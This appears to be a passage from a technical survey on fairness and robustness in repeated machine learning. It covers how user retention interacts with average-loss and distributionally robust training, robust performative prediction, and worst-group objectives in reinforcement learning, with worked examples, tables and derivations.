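Average loss is lowest when θ equals B's share of users, which is 0.4 in the first round. A's loss is then 0.16 and B's is 0.36. A keeps 84% of its 60 users and B keeps 64% of its 40, so after new users arrive, A has 60.4 users and B has 35.6. Retraining then moves θ closer to A's target.

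| Round | Users in A | Users in B | B's share (and θ) | A's loss | B's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 0.400 | 0.160 | 0.360 | 0.240 |
| 1 | 60.4 | 35.6 | 0.371 | 0.138 | 0.396 | 0.233 |
| 2 | 62.1 | 31.5 | 0.337 | 0.113 | 0.440 | 0.223 |
| 3 | 65.1 | 27.6 | 0.298 | 0.089 | 0.493 | 0.209 |

The average loss falls every round, partly because the users with the highest loss are leaving. A developer who tracks only the average would think the service was getting better. B eventually shrinks to about ten users, nearly all of them new, while A gains almost ten users a round.

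The minimax choice is θ = 0.5, which gives both groups a loss of 0.25. Each group then keeps 75% of its users each round, and A goes from 60 to 55 to 51.25, eventually settling at 40, while B stays at 40. After three rounds the service has 88 users, compared with 93 under average-loss training, and the gap keeps widening. A developer who wants as many users as possible therefore has a reason to let B shrink.

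### When a small imbalance grows

With 40 users in each group, average-loss training also chooses θ = 0.5. Each group loses ten users and gains ten, so the group sizes stay the same. Now suppose A has 40 + δ users and B has 40 − δ, where δ is small. At 75% retention, 0.75δ of A's surplus remains in the next round. Retraining also lowers θ by δ/80, which lowers A's loss by about δ/80, so A keeps about 0.5δ more of its users. The surplus becomes about 1.25δ and grows by the same factor each round until it is too large for the approximation to hold. If θ stays at 0.5, A gets no extra retention from retraining, and the surplus is multiplied by 0.75 each round.

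Hashimoto and colleagues derive a general condition for $k$ groups of equal size with equal losses, when the loss is strongly convex. An imbalance grows if

$$\nu + \frac{|\nu'|\,\kappa}{k} > 1,$$

where ν is retention at the balanced point and ν′ is its slope. The number κ measures how far the groups' interests conflict. Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of $G H^{-1} G^\top$, where the rows of $G$ are the gradients of the group losses and $H$ is the second derivative of the average loss. In the example, κ is 1 and the left-hand side is 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25.

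Average-loss training can therefore be stable. It is stable if one model is best for every group, because κ is then zero. It can also be stable if users react only weakly to the loss. If retention in the example were 0.9 − 0.2 × loss, the factor would be 0.95 and imbalances would fade. With absolute instead of squared loss, though, no retention function helps, because the best θ jumps to the larger group's target as soon as the groups differ in size.

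### Protecting groups without labels

Many services don't know which group a user belongs to, so they cannot compute group losses at all. Hashimoto and colleagues instead guard against every distribution $Q$ that is close enough to the data distribution $P$. They measure closeness by the chi-squared divergence

$$D(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[(w(x) - 1)^2\big],$$

where $w(x)$ is the weight that $Q$ gives to example $x$ relative to $P$. The ambiguity set contains every $Q$ whose divergence is at most a radius $r$.

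The radius has to be large enough for the set to include each group's distribution. If a group makes up 20% of the data and doesn't overlap with the rest, reweighting the data set to match that group gives its examples a weight of 5 and all others a weight of 0. The divergence is then 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 1 = 4. In general, a group with share α has a divergence of at most 1/α − 1. Hashimoto and colleagues use $r = (1/\alpha_{\min} - 1)^2$, where $\alpha_{\min}$ is a lower bound on the smallest group's share. For a 20% group this gives 16, which is larger than necessary and makes the method more cautious. The developer has to guess only $\alpha_{\min}$, not who is in the group.

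Searching over all these distributions looks difficult, but the problem has an equivalent (dual) form with a single extra variable η:

$$\max_{Q:\, D(Q \| P) \le r} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;=\; \min_\eta \; \Big\{ C \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell - \eta)_+^2\big]} + \eta \Big\}, \qquad C = \sqrt{1 + r},$$

where $(\ell - \eta)_+$ is the excess of an example's loss over η, or zero if there is none. (Hashimoto and colleagues use the larger constant $\sqrt{1 + 2r}$, which gives a valid but looser bound.)

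It is possible to check directly that this protects a group with share α. Set $r = 1/\alpha - 1$, so that $C = 1/\sqrt{\alpha}$. Then for any η,

$$L_g \;\le\; \eta + \mathbb{E}_{P_g}\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big] \;\le\; \eta + \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{P_g}\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]} \;\le\; \eta + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]}.$$

The last step holds because the group makes up a share α of the data, so its average of a non-negative quantity is at most 1/α times the overall average. This doesn't depend on which group it is, so the bound holds for every group with a share of at least α.

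The developer fixes η and minimises the average of $(\ell - \eta)_+^2$ by gradient descent. Each example's gradient is weighted in proportion to how far its loss exceeds η, and examples with losses below η get zero weight. The developer can tune η like any other hyperparameter or, for convex losses, find it by binary search. The weights play the same role as $q$ in group DRO, but apply to individual examples instead of groups.

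The bound is tight when everyone in a group has the same loss, and loose when a group with a low average loss contains a few people with very high losses, because the method then concentrates on those people. Classification error is an extreme case. Every loss is 0 or 1, so the robust loss depends only on the overall error rate and is the same whether a model spreads its errors evenly or makes them all on one minority. The method can help classifiers only with a graded loss such as the logistic loss, which also measures how wrong a prediction is.

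### Keeping a group's share above a minimum

A bound on each group's loss in one round also limits how many of its users leave before the next. Hashimoto and colleagues turn this into a condition on shares. Suppose that every group's share of current users and of new arrivals is above $\alpha_{\min}$, that every retention rate is below some $\nu_{\max}$, and that the total number of users is at most $\sum_j b_j/(1-\nu_{\max})$. Then group $g$'s share stays above $\alpha_{\min}$ in the next round if

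$$\nu(L_g(\theta_t)) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{(1-\nu_{\max})\, b_g}{\alpha_{\min} \sum_j b_j}.$$

In the two-target example with $\alpha_{\min} = 0.35$ and $\nu_{\max} = 0.8$, retention must be at least 0.714, so a group's loss can be at most 0.286. With θ = 0.5, both losses are 0.25, and B's share stays above 0.35 in every round. Under average-loss training, B's loss starts at 0.36, and its share drops below 0.35 in the second round.

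This condition can hold even if no balanced point exists, unlike the condition for average-loss training. But it holds only if the losses are low enough, which robust training can't always achieve. If every possible model had a loss of at least 0.5 on group B, at least half of B would leave each round. The condition also depends on the retention function and the arrivals, which the developer usually doesn't know. Hashimoto and colleagues concede that the condition is hard to verify in practice.

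### Simulations and the autocomplete study

The main simulation in "Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization" has two groups of equal size and a linear classifier. One boundary classifies both groups accurately, but the best boundary for either group alone is right only half the time on the other. Users leave each group in proportion to its error rate, and 1,000 new users join each group per round. Average-loss training starts out accurate on both groups. Small random differences in accuracy then make one group slightly smaller, and in most of the ten runs that group's accuracy falls rapidly after about 300 rounds. With chi-squared DRO, set for a minimum group share of 20%, accuracy on the minority stays at about 80%. Even when the minority makes up 1% of the data, the robust classifier is right on 75% of the minority.

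They also tested text-autocomplete systems with people, using tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They trained simple next-word models on 366,361 tweets, with African-American English making up 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% of the total. For each mix, they trained one system to minimise average loss and another with chi-squared DRO. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each retyped ten tweets in one dialect with the help of one system, then rated the experience from 1 to 5 and answered yes or no to whether they would use the suggestions in their own writing. Fifty people tested each of the ten systems in each dialect, for 1,000 responses in all.

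Hashimoto and colleagues used the yes/no answers as retention rates to simulate how the two user groups would change over time. For African-American English, chi-squared DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85. Both fell slightly for Standard American English.

The study is evidence that robust training can make a product better for a minority, but weaker evidence about retention. Nobody in the study stayed or left, and the workers typed tweets assigned to them, which need not have been in their own dialect. Under chi-squared DRO, the minority dialect also scored higher than the majority one, which the researchers had not expected. The workers' comments suggested that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, so the training loss did not quite measure what they cared about.

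### High losses that don't come from a neglected group

Without labels, the method cannot distinguish a neglected user from a bad record, because it weights both by how far their loss exceeds η. Suppose η is 0.2, a user whose dialect the model handles badly has a loss of 0.7, and a corrupted record has a loss of 5.2. The excess losses are 0.5 and 5.0, so the corrupted record gets ten times the weight. Classical robust statistics would instead discard the record as an outlier. An adversary could exploit the method's weighting by submitting data that the model can never fit.

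Hashimoto and colleagues raise this objection themselves and leave open whether any algorithm can be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers. Group labels would help, since a few bad records scattered across large groups barely change any group's average loss, but the method is meant for cases where labels are missing. Hashimoto and colleagues also advise against using the method for high-stakes decisions such as loans or admissions, because the high-loss examples may not match the demographic groups that have suffered discrimination.

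### What makes people leave

The retention model assumes that departures depend on the loss. In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) study what happens when a developer equalises some measure between groups but people leave because of something else. The developer knows which group each person belongs to, uses the same kind of retention model, and accepts people whose score is above a threshold.

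If each group can have its own threshold, the developer can minimise each group's loss separately, and the group shares make no difference. But if a fairness rule requires both groups to have the same acceptance rate, the developer cannot set the thresholds independently and has to trade one group's loss against the other's. As a group grows, the thresholds move in its favour, the other group's loss rises, and more of that other group's members leave. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the score distributions, a difference in representation that starts to grow this way keeps growing. The same holds if the rule equalises false-positive rates or imposes a single threshold. In their simulations, the shrinking group could end up as a small minority even when it had more new arrivals than the other. If decisions also gradually change people's scores, the decline can accelerate.

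When people leave because of errors, equalising the two groups' losses makes them leave at the same rate, so their long-run ratio matches the ratio of new arrivals. But applicants for jobs or loans may leave because of rejections, whether or not these are correct. Equal acceptance rates would then keep the groups in proportion, and equal losses might not. Worst-group training likewise protects a group from shrinking only if the loss measures what makes people leave, which a developer would have to find out from the users.

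Even when errors drive departures, a group's average loss can mislead, because people leave individually. *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2023) simulates users who usually stop participating after a wrong prediction, and the developer then loses access to their data. At the start, 60% of the majority group and 40% of the minority group participate. The table shows the fraction of the minority group still participating at the end.

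| Data | Average loss | Minimax over groups | DRO | Planning ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.323 | 0.224 | 0.275 | 0.920 |
| Adult (income) | 0.292 | 0.252 | 0.291 | 0.318 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.271 | 0.256 | 0.184 | 0.274 |

Minimax training kept fewer minority users than average-loss training on all three data sets. One likely reason is that the users who remain are those the classifier already gets right. The minority's measured loss is then low, however badly the model would serve those who left, so minimax training puts less weight on the minority. This cannot happen in the model of Hashimoto and colleagues, because departures leave each group's distribution unchanged. The DRO column tests their method only approximately, since Chen and colleagues set the radius from each group's participation rate.

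The planning method fits a simple model of how participation responds to accuracy, then chooses a sequence of classifiers to maximise final participation. It did far better than the other methods on the synthetic data, where the groups were two well-separated clusters. On the Adult and COMPAS data, with gender as the group, its advantage over average-loss training was small, and minority participation still fell well below the initial 40%.

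Chen and colleagues measure participation within each group, because each group's share of users would stay constant if every group lost users at the same rate. Raab, Boczar and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Participation via Sequential Policies*, also target participation directly and measure unfairness by the variance of participation rates across groups. Their method accounts for how a policy changes who takes part, and they prove that it converges to a fair policy that is at least locally optimal.

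### Leaving for a competitor

Users who leave one service may join another. In the two-target example, a second service could remove the conflict, with one service settling at 0 for group A and the other at 1 for group B. Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) study this kind of switching in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*. In their setup, groups shift their time towards the services that work better for them, and each service updates its model to reduce the average loss of its current users.

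With convex losses, the total loss over all groups and services provably never rises. In almost all stable outcomes, each group uses a single service. In a simulation, three services predicted commute times for six racial groups in Californian census data. The groups ranged from 1.2% to 61% of the population, and each again ended up with one service. A small group can therefore do better than it would with a single provider.

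Competition still doesn't guarantee a good result for the worst-off group. In another simulation, Dean and colleagues repeatedly split one service into two. The total loss fell, but some groups ended up with a higher loss. Even the outcome with the lowest possible total loss can be arbitrarily bad for a very small group, because that group adds almost nothing to the total.

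## Robustness when the data's response to the model is uncertain

A lender who deploys a credit-scoring model can expect applicants to change whatever affects their scores. How much they change depends on how difficult or expensive the changes are, which the lender can only estimate. The lender's guess $D(\theta)$ at the distribution of data that will result from deploying model $\theta$ may therefore be wrong. One way to guard against this is to choose the $\theta$ with the smallest worst-case loss over all distributions close to $D(\theta)$.

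### An ambiguity set that moves with the model

Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, define a model's robust performative risk as its worst expected loss over all distributions within a given distance of $D(\theta)$. They measure distance by the KL divergence. With a radius $r$, the problem is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q:\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, D(\theta)) \le r} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[\ell(x;\theta)].$$

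In group DRO on fixed data, the ambiguity set is the same for every θ. Here it is a ball centred on $D(\theta)$, so changing the model moves the set. If the true distribution for a given model lies inside that model's ball, the model's true loss is at most its robust risk.

Xue and Sun describe several ways the guess could be wrong. The developer may misjudge how costly it is for people to change their features. There may also have been too few deployments. If the data shift by $A\theta$ for some unknown matrix $A$, each new deployment shows only the effect of changing $\theta$ in one direction. Or the developer may know how the population as a whole reacts but care about a minority that reacts differently.

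Using the same radius for every model is crude, because a developer knows $D(\theta)$ well for models that have already been deployed and is much less certain of it for models unlike any of them.

### The dual: exponential weights on reacting data

The inner maximum ranges over infinitely many distributions, but it reduces to a problem in one variable. For any λ > 0, let $Q_\lambda$ be the distribution that gives each example the weight $\exp(\ell(x;\theta)/\lambda)/Z$ relative to $D(\theta)$, where $Z = \mathbb{E}_{D(\theta)}[\exp(\ell/\lambda)]$. For any other distribution $Q$,

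$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, Q_\lambda) = \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, D(\theta)) - \frac{1}{\lambda}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] + \log Z,$$

and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \lambda \log Z + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, D(\theta)) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, Q_\lambda).$$

Inside the ball the middle term is at most $\lambda r$, and the last term can only lower the total. So $\lambda \log Z + \lambda r$ is an upper bound for every λ. It is exact when λ is chosen so that $Q_\lambda$ lies at distance $r$, because then $Q = Q_\lambda$ attains it. (If the ball is too large for such a λ to exist, the bound becomes exact as λ approaches zero.) Hence

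$$\max_{Q:\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, D(\theta)) \le r} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;=\; \inf_{\lambda > 0} \Big\{ \lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D(\theta)}\big[e^{\ell(x;\theta)/\lambda}\big] + \lambda r \Big\}.$$

These are the softmax weights of group DRO, with single examples in place of groups and 1/λ in place of η. Suppose 10% of the examples have a loss of 2 and the rest have a loss of 0.5, for an average of 0.65. With $r = 0.2$, the best λ is almost exactly 1. The weights then raise the share of high-loss examples from 10% to 33%, and the robust risk is 1.00.

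As with group weights, reweighting these examples does not supply the missing data term. For fixed λ, the gradient of the dual is

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_\lambda}[\nabla \ell(x;\theta)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{Q_\lambda}[\nabla \log p_\theta(x)].$$

A developer who weights each example's gradient by $e^{\ell/\lambda}$ computes only the first term. The second is the data term in reweighted form.

### What caution buys

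Group A from the earlier worked example has loss $\theta^2/2 - \theta x$ and an assumed mean of $1 + \theta/4$. If its data is normally distributed with variance 1 and $r = 0.125$, exponential weights only shift the mean, by $\sqrt{2r} = 0.5$. For positive θ, the worst case is a mean 0.5 lower than assumed, which adds $0.5\,\theta$ to the loss.

| Model | θ | Loss if the guess is right | Worst-case loss |
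|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum | 2 | −1.000 | 0.000 |
| Ordinary stable point | 4/3 | −0.889 | −0.222 |
| Robust optimum | 1 | −0.750 | −0.250 |
| Robust stable point | 2/3 | −0.556 | −0.222 |

The ordinary optimum relies heavily on the predicted response, and in the worst case it does no better than θ = 0. The robust optimum does 0.25 worse than the ordinary optimum if the prediction is right and 0.25 better in the worst case.

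Robust retraining has no better a worst case here than ordinary retraining, and its loss is 0.33 higher if the guess is right. Ordinary retraining already stops short of the optimum because it ignores a response that would have helped, and robust retraining stops even further away because it is more cautious. Robust retraining does better when the response is harmful. With a mean of $1 - \theta/4$, ordinary retraining overshoots and has a worst-case loss of 0.08, compared with −0.08 for robust retraining.

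### Optimising with a guessed map

Xue and Sun's algorithm seeks the robust optimum by alternating between two steps. It minimises $\mathbb{E}_{D(\theta)}[e^{\ell/\lambda}]$ over θ with λ fixed, accounting for the effect of θ on the data, then searches for the best λ with θ fixed. The first step is an ordinary performative optimisation problem with a different loss, so any existing method for finding performative optima can solve it. The developer can also choose λ directly instead of setting a radius.

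They bound how much worse the robust optimum is than the true optimum by roughly $\sqrt{r}$ times the standard deviation of the loss at the true optimum. For this bound to hold, the ball must contain the true distribution both at the model the method chooses and at the true optimum, but they state only the first condition. If the guess wrongly predicts terrible data for the best model, the method will avoid that model, however accurate the guess is for the one it picks.

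One experiment used a Kaggle credit-scoring data set and simulated applicants who shift three of nine features to look less risky. The developer assumed a response strength of 0.5, while the true strength varied around that value. A larger radius made the loss more even across the possible strengths, and the robust method's advantage over the ordinary optimum grew with the range of error. In another experiment, the developer had seen enough deployments to learn how two features respond and assumed that the other seven do not. The ordinary optimum was better when this assumption was true, but the robust method had the better worst case when the error was moderate or large.

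A third experiment used synthetic data with a majority and a minority group, where no single linear classifier can fit both well. Stronger exponential weighting narrowed the gap between the groups' losses but raised the average loss. Although training needed no group labels, Xue and Sun still needed a small sample with group labels to choose the weighting strength, aiming to keep the minority's loss at most 25% above the majority's.

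### Robust retraining

Retraining does not require an estimate of the map, because each deployment supplies the data for the next model. For ordinary retraining, Perdomo and colleagues' condition $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$ ensures that successive changes to the model shrink. Moving the deployed model by one unit moves the data by at most $\varepsilon$, which changes the gradient of the loss by at most $\beta\varepsilon$. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least $\gamma$, its minimum then moves by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, which is less than one under the condition.

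With a robust objective, the worst-case distribution can move further than the data do. Peet-Pare and colleagues therefore limit how much further with a factor ω, and their condition becomes $\omega\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. They concede that they don't know when their assumptions hold, since a smooth loss does not guarantee a smooth robust objective. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization*, call the assumptions unrealistic.

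The assumption about ω is very strong because it requires any two models that bring about the same data to have the same worst-case distribution. This fails in the earlier example with targets of 0 and 1. Even if nobody reacts to the model, the worst case puts more weight on group B for θ = 0.2 and on group A for θ = 0.8. The proof has a related problem, since it treats the new model as the best one for the old model's worst-case distribution, whereas robust retraining lets the worst case change while it fits the new model.

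Jia and colleagues also object that a divergence ball around a finite sample contains only reweightings of the observed examples, so it cannot contain a continuous true distribution. This limitation matters if people may react in ways that nobody in the sample has shown, but matters less if the aim is to protect a group that the sample already represents.

Peet-Pare and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging than their theorem. On the credit data, robust retraining converged at a response strength of 1, both methods settled into a small region at 10, and neither converged at 100. In the majority and minority test described earlier, the two groups' accuracies under robust retraining were closest at the weakest response (68.7% and 67.0%).

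Jia and colleagues let the data points move. One of their ambiguity sets is a Wasserstein ball, which contains every distribution that can be reached by moving the data a limited average distance. For some losses, guarding against this ball is the same as adding a convex penalty on the parameters to the ordinary loss. If the penalty is $c$-strongly convex, retraining converges when

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma + c}{\beta}.$$

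With γ = β = 1 and ε = 1.2, ordinary retraining is not guaranteed to converge, but adding a penalty with $c = 0.5$ shrinks the distance to the stable point by a factor of 0.8 each round. The penalty also gives a tighter bound on the loss at the robust stable point, which is worse than the robust optimum by at most $2\varepsilon^2 L^2/(\gamma + c)$, where $L$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the data.

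However, this equivalence is a weakness for worst-group performance. The penalty depends only on θ, so every example keeps its ordinary weight, even in a group with a high loss.

The extra convexity also depends on what the adversary can change. In the credit-scoring test, the penalty is proportional to the squared length of θ (plus a constant) because the ambiguity set covers a whole matrix of coefficients, including some that multiply pairs of parameters and don't depend on any applicant's features. If the adversary could change only the features, the penalty would be proportional to the length of θ itself, and $c$ would be zero.

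The test used 200 training examples, about 3,600 test examples and 50 trials. Robust retraining had little advantage when applicants responded weakly, but it did consistently better when they responded strongly. Both results could equally be described as the effect of a standard squared penalty on the parameters.

Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, replace the limit on distance with a price λ(θ) for moving the data:

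$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D(\theta)}\Big[\max_{x'} \big\{\ell(x';\theta) - \lambda(\theta)\,\|x' - x\|^2\big\}\Big].$$

A lower penalty allows larger shifts. Since the penalty can depend on θ, a developer can be more cautious about some models than others. In each round, the algorithm finds the worst nearby point $x'$ for every example under the current model, then fits the next model to those points. A second version takes a single gradient step instead of fitting the model fully.

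This works only if the adversary's points do not move too much when the model changes. In the group A example, a constant penalty of λ = 1 moves each point down by $\theta_t/2$, so the next model is $\theta_{t+1} = 1 + \theta_t/4 - \theta_t/2 = 1 - \theta_t/4$, which converges to 0.8. With λ = 0.2, the update becomes $1 - 2.25\,\theta_t$ and diverges. More robustness (a smaller λ) therefore makes this algorithm less stable. It makes Jia and colleagues' method more stable, because they solve the full worst-case problem in each round instead of holding the adversary's points fixed.

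In Wang and colleagues' simulation on the credit data, full retraining converged within 20 rounds at response strengths from 1 to 100, while the gradient version was slower and oscillated at 100. Ordinary training was more accurate than the Wasserstein method and a KL-based method when applicants did not react, but less accurate than both at every response strength tested, up to 80.

| Proposal | Ambiguity set | Aim | Main assumptions |
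|---|---|---|---|
| Peet-Pare and colleagues | Divergence ball around the current data | Stable point | Smooth robust objective; worst-case distribution moves little |
| Xue and Sun | KL ball around a guessed map | Optimum | The guess is close enough to the truth |
| Jia and colleagues | Sets that include Wasserstein balls | Stable point | Worst case equals the ordinary loss plus a convex penalty; weak response |
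| Wang and colleagues | Wasserstein distance with a price that can depend on θ | Stable point | Loss strongly convex in θ; price high enough to keep the adversary's problem concave; weak response |

All four papers use the same credit data, and in all of them applicants respond according to a simple formula while their chance of default stays the same. None tests whether its ambiguity set contains the way real applicants respond.

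### From a ball to named groups and policies

A ball around $D(\theta)$ protects a group only if it contains that group's distribution. A group that makes up a share α of the data and does not overlap with the rest lies at a KL divergence of $\log(1/\alpha)$ from $D(\theta)$, which is 1.61 for a 20% group. If poor service reduces its share to 10%, the divergence grows to 2.30, and a ball of radius 1.61 no longer contains it. A large enough ball would protect the group but, as with the chi-squared method, would also contain many mixtures that correspond to no group. A developer with group labels could put a separate, smaller ball around each $D_g(\theta)$ and train for the worst group, although none of the four experiments does this.

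The convergence results are also hard to apply to reinforcement learning, because they require a loss that is convex in the model's parameters, and expected return is generally not concave in a policy's parameters. Mandal and colleagues study performative reinforcement learning, and He and colleagues study performative control, in which the dynamics of a linear system depend on the policy. Both look for a stable solution, which leaves open how to choose a policy when its effect on the environment is uncertain.

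The KL dual can be applied to whole episodes, with minus the return as the loss. However, the probability of an episode includes the policy's own action probabilities, so an adversary who reweights episodes can make the policy appear to choose bad actions more often than it does. This guards against the wrong thing, because the developer knows those action probabilities exactly. To represent uncertainty about the environment alone, the ambiguity set would have to leave $\pi_\theta$ unchanged and vary only the starting states, the transitions and the rewards.

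## Whether the worst-group guarantee survives in reinforcement learning

If the environment does not react to the policy, each group's expected return $J_g$ is a fixed function of the policy, even though every new policy collects different episodes. So the best achievable worst-group return, which is the target in group DRO's game argument, stays the same during training.

On fixed data, convexity in the model's parameters gave the learner low online regret and made it possible to turn the averaged result into a single model. Reinforcement learning needs other ways to achieve both.

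### Groups that differ only in reward

Suppose that all groups share the same starting states and transitions. For example, a delivery robot works in one building, where some users want fast deliveries and others want quiet ones. The occupancy measure of a policy π is

$$d_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \, \mathbf{1}\{s_t = s,\, a_t = a\}\Big],$$

the expected discounted number of times that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. As Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, prove for completeness, the expected return is linear in this quantity:

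$$J_g(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\, r_g(s,a).$$

A non-negative vector $d$ is the occupancy measure of some policy if it satisfies a balance equation for every state $s'$:

$$\sum_a d(s',a) = \rho(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, d(s,a).$$

These equations are linear, so their solutions form a convex set with flat faces. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this set as all weighted averages of the deterministic policies' occupancy measures. Any weighted average of two occupancy measures is therefore the occupancy measure of some policy, which can be recovered by normalising within each state: $\pi(a \mid s) = d(s,a) / \sum_{a'} d(s,a')$.

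The robust problem becomes

$$\max_d \; \min_q \; \sum_g q_g \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, r_g(s,a),$$

which is linear in $d$ for fixed $q$ and linear in $q$ for fixed $d$. Von Neumann's minimax theorem applies, so swapping the max and the min does not change the value. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, solve the same problem as a linear programme. Return gaps work too, because $\max\{J_g^{\text{ref}} - J_g, 0\}$ is convex in $d$.

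The data still depend on the policy here, but the proof holds because the learner chooses $d$, which already describes the data. The proof also requires $P$ to be the same for every policy. If pedestrians gradually adapt to the autonomous vehicles around them, $P$ depends on the policy, the balance equations are no longer linear in $d$, and the proof fails.

Averaging policies also works if one averages their occupancy measures. If $\bar d$ is the average occupancy measure over rounds $1, \dots, T$, its return on each group is exactly the average of the $T$ returns on that group. Averaging action probabilities generally gives a different policy. Suppose one policy passes through a hallway in 90% of episodes and turns left there, while another does so in 10% and turns right. Under the averaged occupancy measure, 90% of visits to the hallway lead to a left turn, but averaging the action probabilities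 gives 50%.

The learner can also achieve low regret, at least in small problems. *Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes* (2019) treats the learner as choosing an occupancy measure in each episode, which turns the problem into online convex optimisation even if the rewards keep changing. Zahavy and colleagues prove a similar regret bound for UCRL2, which plans optimistically among the transition probabilities that fit its data. UCRL2's average regret over $K$ rounds shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$, up to a logarithmic factor, but grows in proportion to the number of states.

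Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, had already built an algorithm on this argument. Their learner watches an expert but does not know the reward, which is a weighted average of $k$ known features. An adversary chooses the weights, so each feature plays the role of one group's reward. In each of $T$ rounds, the algorithm solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem for the current weights, estimates how much of each feature the resulting policy collects, and lowers the weights of the features on which the policy did well. The output is a mixed policy, in which the learner picks one of the $T$ policies at random at the start of an episode and follows it to the end. If there is no expert, setting the expert's feature totals to zero leaves exactly the worst-group problem.

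The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of $k$, but it can still be large. With ten features, γ = 0.9 and no other errors, returns lie between −10 and 10, and a guarantee within 0.3 of the best worst case takes about 104,000 rounds. A guarantee within 3 takes about 1,000. There may be no single policy in the mixture that meets the guarantee for every group, since a different policy may be the good one for each group. Syed and Schapire remark that at least one policy in the mixture must meet the guarantee on its own, but this applies to one fixed reward function, for which some policy does at least as well as the average.

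### Averaged policies and final policies

A policy can be optimal under the worst-case group weights and still do badly on the worst-off group. Park and colleagues give an example with a single state and three actions, whose rewards per step on two objectives are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The worst-case weights are ½ and ½. Under these weights, the first two actions each have a weighted reward of 1.5 and the third has 1, so always taking the first action is optimal, and so is always taking the second. Either policy gives one objective zero reward, whereas choosing between the two actions with equal probability at every step gives each objective an average of 1.5.

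Maximising a weighted sum of the groups' rewards may not find the robust policy. The weighted sum is itself a reward function, and every reward function has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas the robust policy may have to be random. The robust policy does maximise the weighted objective, as in the convex supervised case, but policies that are terrible for one group can maximise it too.

In training, this can make the weights and the policy cycle. Suppose a policy picks action 1 with probability $p$ and action 2 otherwise. Action 1 gives group 1 one point and action 2 gives group 2 one point, so the groups' returns are $p$ and $1-p$. Each group's loss is one minus its return, and the weights start at 0.60 and 0.40 with a step size of 0.5. The best response is $p = 1$, which gives group 2 nothing. Group 1's weight then falls to 0.48, so the best response becomes $p = 0$, which gives group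 1 nothing. Group 1's weight returns to 0.60 and the cycle repeats. Each group's average return over the cycle is 0.5, as the theory guarantees, but every policy in it has a worst-group return of zero.

Slowing the policy down doesn't fix this. If both sides take exponential steps of size 0.5 at the same time, they circle the balanced point, and near that point their distance from it grows by about 3% per round. One circuit takes about 26 rounds and roughly doubles the distance. *Multiplicative weights, equalizers, and P=PPAD* (2016) notes that, in general, the exponential update finds the value of a zero-sum game, but the equilibrium may repel it.

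Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* warns that such a loop can arise between a classifier and a learner trying to fool it if each training round uses only the opponent's current strategy. It recommends multiplicative weights, but their strong guarantees apply to the average over rounds. The adversary in the example above was already using multiplicative weights.

A developer who wants the averaged guarantee can deploy the mixture, but has to keep many policies. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) works with a distribution over policies for a warehouse problem. Whether a mixture is acceptable depends on the application. The random draw can give a user a policy that fails them for the whole episode, and a good expected return helps little if there is only one episode.

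Park and colleagues instead add a bonus of α times the policy's entropy, which makes the best response unique and lets it change smoothly with the weights. With α = 0.1, the two-action game no longer cycles. The best responses are $p$ = 0.88, 0.53 and 0.49 in the first three rounds, and they converge to 0.5. With this weight step size, α has to be above 0.0625 to prevent cycling.

The bonus also distorts what the policy optimises. In the three-action example, α = 1 makes the policy choose the inferior third action 23% of the time, which lowers the reward on each objective from 1.5 to 1.38 per step. A smaller α reduces this loss but makes the policy react more sharply to the weights, so the weights have to move more slowly.

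### Groups with different dynamics

If the groups differ in their transitions, the same policy produces a different occupancy measure $d_g$ in each group. A policy that depends only on the current state, and not on the group, must choose actions with the same probabilities in every group, so the ratios $d_g(s,a)/\sum_{a'} d_g(s,a')$ must be equal across groups in every state that is reached in all of them. This condition is not linear, and the average of two solutions can violate it.

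Raskin (2014) introduced a model of this situation in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*. The model has one set of states and actions and several possible transition functions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes this model as a robust problem in which nature picks one transition function at the start and keeps to it.

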